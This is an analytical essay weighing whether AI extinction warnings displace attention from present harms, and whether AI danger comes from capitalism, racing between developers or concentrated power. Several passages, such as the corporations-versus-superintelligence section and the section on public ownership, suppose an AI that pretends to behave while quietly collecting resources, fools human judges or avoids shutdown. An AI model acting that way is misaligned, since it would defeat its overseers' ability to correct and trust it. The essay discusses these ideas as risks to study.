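Warnings of extinction from AI received a burst of coverage in the spring of 2023. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" went up. They should have dropped if the warnings had crowded out those concerns. Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender, who criticized the warnings, both gained Twitter followers in sudden jumps during or just after the coverage.

This evidence doesn't settle the matter, because ChatGPT was drawing people to every AI topic at once. We can try to remove that effect statistically by checking whether searches for a present harm rose or fell with searches for existential risk when general interest in AI stayed the same. Most topics showed no clear relationship in 2022 and 2023. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased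 AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. These estimates are shaky because they assume that no hidden cause affects both kinds of search, which is surely false, and because most people who look up copyright aren't thinking about AI.

Environmental politics is a rough parallel, where air pollution is the present harm and climate change is the larger, less certain one. Air pollution's share of deaths fell worldwide, though not in the poorest countries, over three decades in which climate change became a leading political concern. The share might have fallen faster if climate change had received less attention, so the parallel shows only that attention to a large future danger need not stop progress on a present one.

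By 2025, some people who worry about extinction had begun to doubt that the warnings held the public's attention at all. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would move Americans to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025 they showed these to 1,063 people. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Unlike rating scales, this method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose.

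Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. The messages about children were the most consistent, and all three did well. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Search data fitted the same pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but the peak was low. Searches about AI and suicide jumped far higher in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until then, when they also rose.

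This test measured which messages people preferred, not whether hearing about extinction made them care less about jobs, and some theme had to come last because the choice was forced. Choosing a message is also much easier than writing to a representative. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom thought of political action, and often felt it was up to them to retrain. Opinion may also have changed since the test, which came almost a year before the public quarrel of September 2026.

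Still, the result counts against a simple version of the distraction claim, since warnings that move so few people are unlikely to be drawing many away from other causes. It also gives little support to critics of corporate power, because messages about inequality were among those that people tended to pick as least compelling. The messages that worked described a threat to one's own job or child.

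Trippenbach and colleagues think attention could flow from familiar harms to catastrophic risk, the opposite of what critics describe. Anger about chatbots and suicide might lead to safety testing, independent audits and clearer liability, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They admit that the response might stop at age limits and warning labels. Their organisations want public pressure for action on catastrophic risk, so this hopeful theory also suits their aims.

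Extinction warnings could also draw the attention of a few hundred ministers, donors and researchers away from other harms without having that effect on the general public. Opinion surveys would miss this shift, but it would appear in what institutions do.

### Laws and grants

In October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more speculative dangers. The British government's AI Safety Summit, held days later, fits the distraction claim better. Of its four roundtables on risk, three covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to addressing current harms. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, provided that those processes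 do address them.

Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the argument from urgency with Lazar and Howard, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about distraction, having changed his mind more than a year earlier. He considered the effects on individual opinions and on groups that lobby for policy separately, and thought the evidence supported neither worry. In his view, campaigners on present harms and on catastrophic risk had often benefited from each other's work since the 2023 order, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

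Grants made in 2023 show no early collapse in funding for work on AI's present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. It also gave $1.1 million over two years to Timnit Gebru's institute, which in 2021 had received $1 million over three years. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying how soon they would spend it.

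These figures come from only a few months after the warnings began, and foundations can take longer than that to change what they fund. The figures also cover a handful of successful applicants, so they don't show how many similar groups funders turned away.

US state legislators introduced fewer than 200 bills on AI in 2023, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 634 bills and 99 new laws in 2024, then 1,208 bills and 144 new laws in 2025. Sixty-seven of the 2025 laws dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. That year, California and New York also passed the first state safety laws for frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

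There is no sign that the frontier bills have displaced deepfake laws. Ballotpedia (2024) counted an average of 28 deepfake bills a year from 2019 to 2023, and 294 in 2024. States had passed 52 deepfake laws by 10 July 2024 and 64 by the same date in 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025). Ryan (2026), in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, counted only 58 by late July 2026, but also found that 48 states already had a law on pornographic deepfakes. The small drop may just mean that there is less left to do.

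Child safety grew fastest. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reports that in the first half of the year states introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which are programs people talk to as friends or partners, and passed 14. Most of the laws require warnings that the chatbot is not human, along with measures against self-harm and sexual content for minors. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, use a narrower definition and count twelve states with such laws by September, including two that acted in 2025.

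Those two were California and New York, which also passed their frontier safety laws that year. If work on catastrophic risk left legislators no time for protecting children, the effect should have appeared first in these two states. Illinois fits this argument less well because it has since passed a frontier law but is not among the twelve states. The other ten states have no comparable frontier law, so a critic could say that they had more time for chatbots. States differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle much.

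Critics have the most to complain about on discrimination. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" in 2026 of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. The main loss was in Colorado, which in 2024 had passed the first state law on AI used for important decisions about jobs, housing, health care and education. The legislature replaced that law in May 2026. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) explains that companies no longer have a specific duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination or to assess the impact of their systems. People can still learn that an automated system helped decide their case, and can sometimes ask for a human to review the decision.

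Extinction warnings don't seem to have caused this. Colorado's governor had reservations about the law from the day he signed it, and the legislature had tried to amend it twice in 2025. In April 2026 xAI, founded by Elon Musk, who has warned of extinction for years, sued to block the law, mainly on free-speech grounds. The Justice Department moved to join the case with a claim under the Constitution's equal protection clause. Alston & Bird (2026) report that the state's attorney general then agreed to delay enforcement. Critics may resent that Musk's company sued over a law on present harms, but xAI was attacking the law directly, and Colorado's legislators had not forgotten about discrimination, since they had argued over the law for two years.

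Federal pressure probably influenced the choice of subjects elsewhere too. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome". The order named child safety and data centres among the subjects that states could still regulate, and states then passed many laws on both. Brennen thinks both subjects would have attracted plenty of attention anyway.

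Frontier regulation was also moving slowly when discrimination legislation collapsed. If frontier safety had been taking legislators' time from discrimination, frontier bills should have been multiplying. By July 2026, only Illinois was close to passing a new frontier law, and by October it had one, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections from the California and New York approach. In Europe, the Commission proposed changes to the EU's AI Act in November 2025 to cut costs for business and help innovation. Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) attributes the Act's delay to worries about innovation and competitiveness, which also lay behind the American order. Opposition to regulation explains more of this record than competition between two groups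 that both want regulation.

However, the totals can mislead. The 67 deepfake laws don't help someone worried about wrongful decisions on benefits, and only 28 of the 144 laws passed in 2025 placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Rising totals also don't show what legislators would have done without the extinction warnings. They might have passed 90 deepfake laws instead of 67, or defended Colorado's law more firmly.

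### How to measure displacement in institutions

Checking is useful because legislators and funders have to divide their time and money while people still disagree about the size of the extinction risk. They would divide them better if they knew what each choice would take away from other problems. If people agreed about the size of the risk, they would have little left to argue about, and there would be less reason to check.

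Hearings are a good place to start, because legislatures publish their schedules and often recordings. Researchers could count the hours that each committee spends on discrimination, child safety, workers and other present harms before and after a major extinction warning. They would then compare committees whose work includes frontier models with similar committees that deal only with present uses of AI, such as hiring or insurance. If *E* stands for hours on present harms in the first group and *C* for hours in the second, the estimated effect is

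*D* = (*E* after − *E* before) − (*C* after − *C* before)

Suppose the first group goes from 40 hours to 44 while the second goes from 40 to 50. Then *D* is 4 − 10, or −6. The warning would have taken six hours away from present harms, even though the committees spent more time on them than before. A count of hearings or laws would not show this.

The comparison works only if both groups were changing at the same pace before the warning, which researchers can check using data from earlier years. In spring 2023, the effects of extinction warnings are hard to separate from those of ChatGPT. The September 2026 warnings came after most state legislatures had finished for the year, so any effect on state hearings would mostly show up in the 2027 sessions.

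An experiment could test cause and effect more cleanly. Researchers could offer several hundred legislative offices a choice of three free briefings from a list of ten, most of them on present harms and a few on catastrophic risk. Before choosing, a random half of the offices would receive a well-argued warning about extinction, and the rest would receive a note of the same length about something unrelated to AI. If the offices that received the warning booked fewer briefings on present harms, that would be evidence of displacement. A rating scale cannot detect this kind of displacement because it doesn't limit how many issues people can rate highly. The researchers could repeat the offer six months later to see whether the effect lasts.

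To check whether extinction risk has drawn grants away from other harms, funders would have to share their rejected applications and the source of any money they spend on extinction risk. The source matters because money moved from a programme on biased algorithms reduces funding for that work, while money from a new donor or a programme on asteroids does not. To check expert time, researchers could follow people who were working on present harms in 2022 and record what they work on each year. They would also have to count newcomers, since a field that loses ten people to extinction research and gains thirty others has not shrunk, though it may have lost its most experienced members.

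Researchers running such a study should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, such as a 10% drop in the hours or money spent addressing present harms. If the estimate then ranged from a 3% loss to a 5% gain, critics would have to accept that displacement, if there is any, is small. If every figure in the range were a loss of more than 10%, people who issue extinction warnings would have to weigh that loss against the benefits of their warnings.

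## Checking whether the danger comes from capitalism

People who blame capitalism for the danger from AI can mean two different things. Some think that fear of AI is really fear of corporations, and that the runaway machine is only a metaphor for companies that already exist, in which case there may be no separate danger to explain. Others accept that AI could be very dangerous and blame competition for profit. If they are right, the danger should shrink or disappear if someone other than a profit-seeking company owned the same technology, and we can test that prediction.

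### Fear of AI as fear of corporations

The best-known version of the first view is *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017). Chiang borrows an example from Elon Musk, in which an AI that picks strawberries keeps improving until it destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks every technology start-up wishes it could grow exponentially like this and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly. He argues that billionaires have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", expecting a superintelligence to stop at nothing because that is how they behave.

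Chiang did not think the warnings were a ploy. If they were, he wrote, Mark Zuckerberg ought to be issuing the loudest ones, but Zuckerberg was complacent about AI. Four years later he generalized the claim. *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* quotes him as telling the journalist Ezra Klein that most fears about AI, and most fears of technology, are "best understood as fears about capitalism".

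Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, made a similar comparison in *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018), a talk he gave to a hackers' congress in December 2017. He calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and applies instrumental convergence to them. Whether a company builds electric cars or sells life insurance, it needs revenue, and it may try to bend the rules to get it. His example is the car industry, together with the oil, road-building and insurance businesses around it. About 1.25 million people die on the roads each year, a catastrophic harm that nobody intended, though people also died on the roads of socialist countries.

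The idea is older than either writer. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described large organisations as "machines of flesh and blood", by which he meant government bureaus, laboratories and armies as well as corporations. Most of these can exist without capitalism. In *Why We Fear AI* (2025), Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer return to the narrower version of the idea and interpret nightmares about AI as nightmares about capitalism.

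In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepts much of Chiang's comparison but rejects his conclusion. He agrees that markets relentlessly optimize for money, much as evolution optimizes for reproduction, and that neither accounts for everything people value. But he argues that this resemblance doesn't make dangerous AI impossible, just as a fusion power plant's resemblance to a star doesn't make fusion plants impossible. If corporations do behave like machines with the wrong goals, that seems a reason to take the danger from such machines seriously.

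Alexander was also wary of the diagnosis. He had often seen amateur therapists hear a patient say "I think my husband hates our kids", decide that the patient was projecting, and then be shocked to learn that the husband was abusing the children. In any case, Alexander traces the worry to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, rather than to billionaires, and says that the technology industry took it up later.

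Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, since Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI only to illustrate it. That defence works for most of Chiang's essay. But Chiang also wrote that "we don't need to worry about Google's DeepMind research division", which is a claim about AI, and the faults of corporations are not evidence for it.

Chiang did have some arguments about the machines themselves. He argued that superintelligence is so vague an idea that we could just as well imagine a mathematician that does nothing but prove theorems. But even that machine could prove more theorems with more computers, and none if someone switched it off. He also found it odd that an AI could outwit everyone yet never consider whether strawberry fields everywhere were a good idea. But Chiang himself compares such an AI to a company, and Alexander points out that people at Facebook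 know users enjoy their offline friendships, while the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A machine could likewise understand what we want without pursuing it.

Chiang later criticized the idea that a program could keep designing better versions of itself. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he found the assumptions behind such an "intelligence explosion" less plausible the more he examined them. This argument has nothing to do with capitalism, and it is a better kind of argument because evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research can count for or against it.

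### How a corporation differs from a superintelligence

Large corporations have existed for a long time without killing everyone. Whether that is reassuring about AI depends on what has kept corporations in check. Yudkowsky examines the relevant properties in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*.

Corporations are more intelligent than individuals only at some tasks. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could, because engineers can divide the work. Other tasks are hard to divide. Yudkowsky imagines Microsoft trying to beat the world champion at the board game Go in 2010. It could have picked its strongest player, but thousands of weaker colleagues would have added little, and the champion would still have won. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team drawn from the rest of the world. Bostrom describes three kinds of superintelligence, which come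 from speed, combining many minds, and better thinking. AISafety.info puts corporations closest to the second kind.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the benefit of adding employees can shrink. Suppose each employee proposes one strategy, the strategies' quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the company always picks the best. With ten employees, the best strategy scores about 131 on average. With a hundred it scores about 150, and with a thousand about 165. Real companies would do worse, since colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers don't always recognise the best one. Hiring more people wouldn't help at all if the winning idea were one that no human could think of or recognise.

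AI also differs from companies in speed. A company can put a thousand people to work at once, but it can't make a decision faster than the people responsible for it. Governments are slow too, so they have some chance of keeping up with companies. An AI system could think and act faster than any official. Stross dismissed talk of runaway self-improvement, but he still said that the law already works poorly against corporations and would do even worse against true AIs that "evolve too fast" for it.

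An AI system can also run more copies of itself as soon as it has more chips, while to grow, a company has to recruit people, train them and persuade them to cooperate. Yudkowsky assumes the copies would coordinate perfectly. That is far from certain, but they would at least start with the same abilities and much the same goals.

Perhaps the most important difference is that corporations consist of people, so a corporation with a plan that required everyone's death would need help from people who would die. Tobacco companies have done terrible things, but, as Yudkowsky says, their employees would balk at being turned into paperclips. (This refers to a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.) Employees also get lazy, resign and, like the OpenAI whistleblowers in 2024, talk to the authorities.

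Corporations also need workers and customers, and one that killed its customers would soon go bankrupt. AI systems depend on people too for now, but nothing guarantees that they always will. Alexander explored this possibility in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), where machines replace managers as well as workers, and automated companies keep mining resources and expanding without any people. Such a company would lack most of the features that make ordinary corporations controllable, and citizens would lose bargaining power long before companies reached that point.

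The last difference is that companies are more exposed to the law than AI systems are. Courts can fine a company, seize its property or dissolve it, and they can send its directors to prison. The threat to directors matters because their interests differ from the company's. Yudkowsky observes that if a firm had a rival's chief executive murdered, the firm would get most of the benefit while a few individuals risked prison. An AI system has no body to lock up and currently owns no property to seize. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes giving AI agents a corporate form, so that courts could confiscate a misaligned agent's assets and extinguish it. One objection is that this would hand resources to an agent that was only pretending to behave. The paper argues that such an agent would collect resources anyway, in less visible ways. That may be right, but the arrangement would work only while the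 courts remained stronger than the agent.

Yudkowsky's comparison is a little unfair because he defines the machine as wanting to kill everybody, and nobody knows whether a real system would. Still, the other differences between the machine and a corporation don't depend on that assumption. Corporations show that an organisation can pursue something most people don't want, even when many of its members know better. But they are a poor guide to whether we could stop a superintelligence from doing the same, because the things that restrain corporations are mostly human.

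### Competition for profit

People who hold the second view accept that the danger is real and ask who is creating it. Garrison Lovely takes this view in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Lovely writes that the meaningful divide is between people trying to make AI more profitable and people trying to make it more human. An AI that could do any job would be capitalists' ideal worker, with no wages and no union. It might also become too valuable to stop. Lovely remarks that people who say "just unplug it" might find it easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange.

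James Miller, an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, reaches a similar conclusion from the other end of politics. He explains extinction risk as an externality that is unusually hard to deal with. Neighbours can bargain with a noisy bakery, but if the bakery fills a city with smoke, the city needs a government. Smoke that spread around the world would need many governments to cooperate, which is harder. Cooperation would be harder still if the damage came much later, or if experts disagreed about whether the smoke was harmful. The risk from AI has all these features, while the profits are huge and immediate.

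Competition can then keep people working on something they all fear. A company will soon replace an engineer who resigns, so resigning reduces the danger only to the extent that the replacement is worse at the job. A company that slows down falls behind competitors that don't. Miller suggests letting AI companies agree to slow down together, which competition law would normally forbid. He admits that this could make them dangerously powerful. Each company would also be tempted to break the agreement.

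Most polluters can live away from their pollution, but an executive whose AI kills everyone dies too. Why wouldn't self-interest be enough to make companies careful? *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this question with a mathematical model of two firms that care only about profit. Each can develop AI at any pace, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, there is some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

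If the chance of disaster is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, permanent racing is no longer stable, and firms do better by waiting for safety to catch up. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they release a product. So the profit motive can lead firms to be cautious, provided that they believe the danger is large and can see what their rival is doing.

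The model also supports the critics on one point. Its firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also cared about losses to the rest of society, as a good public owner presumably would.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much of the danger comes from the contest for commercial leadership. In this model, three laboratories race from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a common rule chosen to serve their joint interests, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

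The laboratories go faster than the common rule would allow because each hopes to win a larger market share by arriving first, and each bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. Removing the commercial contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk. But the two causes strengthen each other, so the share attributed to each depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

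These figures come from a scenario, and Gan says they are not estimates. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would choose to spend half their computing power on research. Still, the model supports a reasonable case that competition could account for much of the danger. It is less clear that the competition has to be commercial, because the equations would be the same if the prize were military superiority instead of market share.

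### A race with rivals but no private owners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of an AI race without markets. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

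A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, they know each other's capabilities, and *e* is 0.5. The stronger team wants to be careful, so it chooses a safety level of 0.8, which gives it a score of 0. The weaker team can then win with any safety level below 0.5, for an expected payoff of just under 0.5. If it lets the stronger team win, its expected payoff is only 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. So it cuts its precautions to get ahead, and the stronger team has to cut its own in response.

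The safety cuts stop when the stronger team's safety level has fallen to 0.6. To win, the weaker team would then have to cut its own safety level below 0.3, for a payoff of less than 0.3. Losing gives it an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it has no reason to cut further. The stronger team wins with a 40% chance of disaster, which is more risk than either team wanted.

In general, the winner's safety level is the gap between the two best teams divided by their enmity:

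*s* = (capability gap) / *e*

If the result is more than 1, the winner simply takes every precaution. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, which gives these figures:

| Capability gap | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Close races between enemies are the most dangerous. Adding teams also raises the danger, because it tends to narrow the gap between the two leaders. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. With two teams, the chance falls to 50% if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. This seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden progress makes restraint harder, but the firms in their model can watch each other and respond over time, while these teams choose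 only once.

The formula has no term for shares, wages or prices. The rival teams could be companies, ministries or armies, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations as one way to reduce enmity. Profit could still increase *e*, if the winner takes the whole market, or attract more teams, but other motives can do the same. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the players are countries, and the size of the winner's advantage plays the same role as enmity does here. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise describes states dismantling their safeguards because they think coming second would be unbearable.

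The model also makes the large assumption that any team can make its system completely safe by going slowly enough. Suppose instead that even the best known precautions leave a 20% chance of disaster. A team with no rivals and no hurry would still face that 20% chance if it went ahead, so ending competition would not by itself eliminate the risk. Competition would increase the risk, because teams would take fewer precautions and have less time to discover better ones.

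### Changing the owner

We can now keep the technology the same and change who owns it. Suppose that the staff and users of one leading company turn it into a cooperative. No outside shareholders demand a return, and the members may care more than investors do about privacy, working conditions and whether the product is good for people. But the cooperative still has competitors, and if it slows down alone, they may slow only a little or not at all. In Gan's model, when one laboratory adopts the safer pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than it would if the same rule applied to every laboratory.

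If every leading AI company became a state laboratory, the pressure to please investors would disappear, but the rivalry between states would remain and could be worse than the one between companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for alignment work, encourage secrecy and make it harder to cooperate on safety research. Officials might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind.

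Soviet history supports the worry that ending capitalism would not remove the danger. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it built nuclear and biological weapons, and its safety record was hardly better than that of capitalist countries. Anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people, and a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986.

Governments might still be less eager than companies to build AI that can replace most workers. A company that no longer has to pay wages keeps the savings. A government may get economic growth and a stronger army, but it also gets mass unemployment and an angry public. Its planners also have less to gain personally from spending a large part of the national income on computer chips. So a world where state laboratories develop AI might well reach dangerous AI later than a capitalist one. That delay could matter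 a great deal if safety researchers used the time well, and it is probably the best argument for blaming capitalism for some of the danger.

China is the closest thing to a test of whether the danger comes from capitalism, because the state sets the priorities and provides part of the investment. The test is imperfect, since many Chinese developers are also companies that want to make money. In their August 2026 essay *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders write that Chinese developers are producing smaller, cheaper and more efficient models and giving them away, partly in the hope of increasing China's influence.

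Free models help people who cannot afford expensive ones, make it harder for a few American companies to control the market, and need less energy. But China is still competing with the United States, so this kind of ownership has not ended the race. As a reader pointed out in the comments under the essay, giving models away also gives everyone whatever dangerous abilities the models have, such as skill at breaking into computers. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

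Swiss public research funders, universities and supercomputing centres built an AI model called Apertus with neither a profit motive nor a great-power rivalry driving them. They trained it on data they had checked was licensed for that use, with existing public computers and hydropower. This addresses several common complaints about AI companies, including that they take other people's work and harm the environment. The developers also have less reason to make a model that flatters people to keep them talking.

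We can learn much less from Apertus about loss of control. It is well behind the leading models, so it lacks the abilities that people fear, and it would be just as harmless in that respect if a private company owned it. The Swiss have shown that a public body can decline to join the race, but they have not shown, or tried to show, that one could control a superintelligence.

The most favourable case for the critics would be a single public body that owned every advanced AI laboratory in the world and had no investors or rivals. If racing is the whole problem, this should remove the danger. It would probably remove much of it, because the body could test a system for years or decide not to build it.

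But if a publicly owned project did go ahead, it would face the same technical difficulty as any other. The experiment's funding did not cause the agent to walk past the coin, and public ownership would not make human judges harder to fool. If the system had goals of its own and a reason to avoid being shut down, a public owner would be no better protected than a private one.

A public owner would not always be willing to switch a system off either. Lovely's point about the stock exchange applies equally to a health service or an army that had come to rely on AI. Some people also accept the risk for reasons that have little to do with money. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems through rewards, has said that AI could displace us and that "we should not resist succession". Someone who believes this could work for a government ministry as easily as for a company.

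### Which problems are technological

Schneier and Sanders think people confuse AI's technological problems with questions about incentives under capitalism. The technological problems include mixing up facts and falling for stupid tricks. The questions about incentives include how widely people share the benefits, who pays for the electricity and whether publishers lose their revenue. In their example, the same AI assistant could leave a doctor more time to listen to patients, or managers could use it to give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors.

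The division is useful, but some problems fall on both sides. Schneier and Sanders point out that AI models still flatter people and sound confident when they have no grounds to be. Those are technical faults, but companies have little incentive to fix them because users like being flattered.

They then argue that proposals to pause AI research, stop building data centres or have the federal government screen frontier models treat the technology as the problem and ignore the social system around it. They would rather steer AI towards the public benefit than slow it down. Their proposed reforms include making companies pay for the energy they use and the environmental damage they do, taxing and redistributing profits, enforcing antitrust law, and requiring corporations to look after people besides their majority shareholders.

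Their essay does not mention loss of control, so we have to decide whether it is a problem of technology or of capitalism. They say that AI systems have become "better at staying within their guardrails", and they count this as progress on a technological problem. By the same reasoning, a system that leaves its guardrails and that nobody can stop is also a technological problem. The decision to release it too early, because a competitor was about to release something similar, is a problem of capitalism.

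If all their reforms succeeded, AI companies would pay their full electricity bills and high taxes, and their boards would answer to workers and the public. This would help somewhat, because development would be more expensive and probably slower, and cautious employees would have more say. But a company could meet all these obligations and still build a system whose goals it had failed to specify. Making the company pay for the harm afterwards would be impossible if the system had killed everyone.

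For this danger, slowing development is a more direct response than Schneier and Sanders acknowledge, since it gives researchers time to work on the technical part. Their best objection is that China's success with open models makes any pledge to hold back futile. That is a serious problem, but it comes from having rivals, and redistributing American profits would not remove it. Schneier seems to think the danger is real. As the same reader noted, he has praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of extinction from superintelligence, as a sober account of "the very real risks of AI".

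One of the reforms, breaking up large AI companies, could even make a race more dangerous. It would weaken a company's hold on the market, but it could also replace one competitor with several. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually mean less safety, and Gan also finds that the total risk rises as laboratories join the race. Merging the laboratories would have the opposite effect, but it would put the technology in even fewer hands.

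## Checking whether the danger comes from inequality and concentrated power

Advanced AI owned by very few people would be dangerous even if it did exactly what they wanted. Some critics think this is the real threat. They argue that if AI does most of the work, its owners will no longer need everyone else, and that people who aren't needed will lose their political rights as well as their jobs. This could end liberal democracy without an accident, a terrorist attack or an AI with goals of its own.

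The lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick makes this form of the case in his 2026 essay *Extinction-level capitalism*. The title refers to the extinction of "democratic possibility". He regards the death of every human as a remote danger, like a lightning strike, and thinks AI could much more easily destroy a way of life. Butterick represents plaintiffs who are suing AI companies, so he is not neutral, but his argument doesn't depend on trusting him.

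Butterick begins with a tomato harvester that the political theorist Langdon Winner described in 1980. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine in the 1950s, and it worked well, but only large growers could afford it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs disappeared. The damage came from the machine's success, so a more reliable harvester would have made things worse. Butterick expects AI to do the same to office work, because AI companies are mainly selling a way to replace employees.

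If he is right, research on misalignment won't help with this danger. An AI that followed its owner's instructions perfectly would replace workers faster than one that kept making mistakes.

### Why rulers need citizens

The argument rests on the theory that people gained political rights because rulers needed things from them. Rulers had to get money for wars and roads from their subjects, who could ask for a say in return. The historian Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, calls this the fiscal bargain and says there is also "no representation without taxation". People had similar leverage when rulers needed their sons as soldiers.

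*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies this reasoning to modern governments and companies. It argues that these organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A government funded by income tax benefits from good schools and honest courts because they make its citizens more productive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that rulers need people to carry out their orders. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its police and army with people, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

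AI could weaken all these kinds of leverage. If AI systems produce most of the wealth, governments can tax the companies that own them instead of wages. If drones and surveillance software keep order, there are fewer soldiers and police officers who could refuse orders. A government would then lose much less by ignoring its citizens, even if they kept all their legal rights.

Butterick reports that in 2023 the US government got 48% of its revenue from income taxes and 36% from payroll taxes. If all of this came from wages, a strike that stopped half of all paid work would cost the government 42% of its revenue for as long as it lasted. If automation cut the share of revenue that comes from wages to 20%, the same strike would cost 10%. The 42% figure is too high, because people also pay income tax on investments.

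Drago and Laine expect AI to replace company staff from the most junior up. Companies stop hiring junior staff, which is easier than firing anyone, then wait for a recession or a bad quarter to lay people off. Managers go next, and eventually some boards replace the executives too. A company that refuses loses to its automated competitors. They call the result the intelligence curse, in which powerful organisations have little reason to invest in people because the wealth comes from AI. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but the government would have no economic reason to pay for the schools.

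People without jobs would still need an income. Butterick accepts the industry's promise that AI will raise living standards, and asks who would hand out the "goodies". He thinks AI companies would probably do it themselves, as in the company towns of the late nineteenth century, because they would prefer that to paying high taxes. People would then depend on a private contract instead of a public law. A company could cut off anyone who insulted it, whereas an American who insults the government still gets unemployment benefits because the constitution protects free speech.

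This is the most speculative part of his essay. Governments already run large benefit systems, and voters would have strong reason to demand taxes on AI companies while they still had the power to get them.

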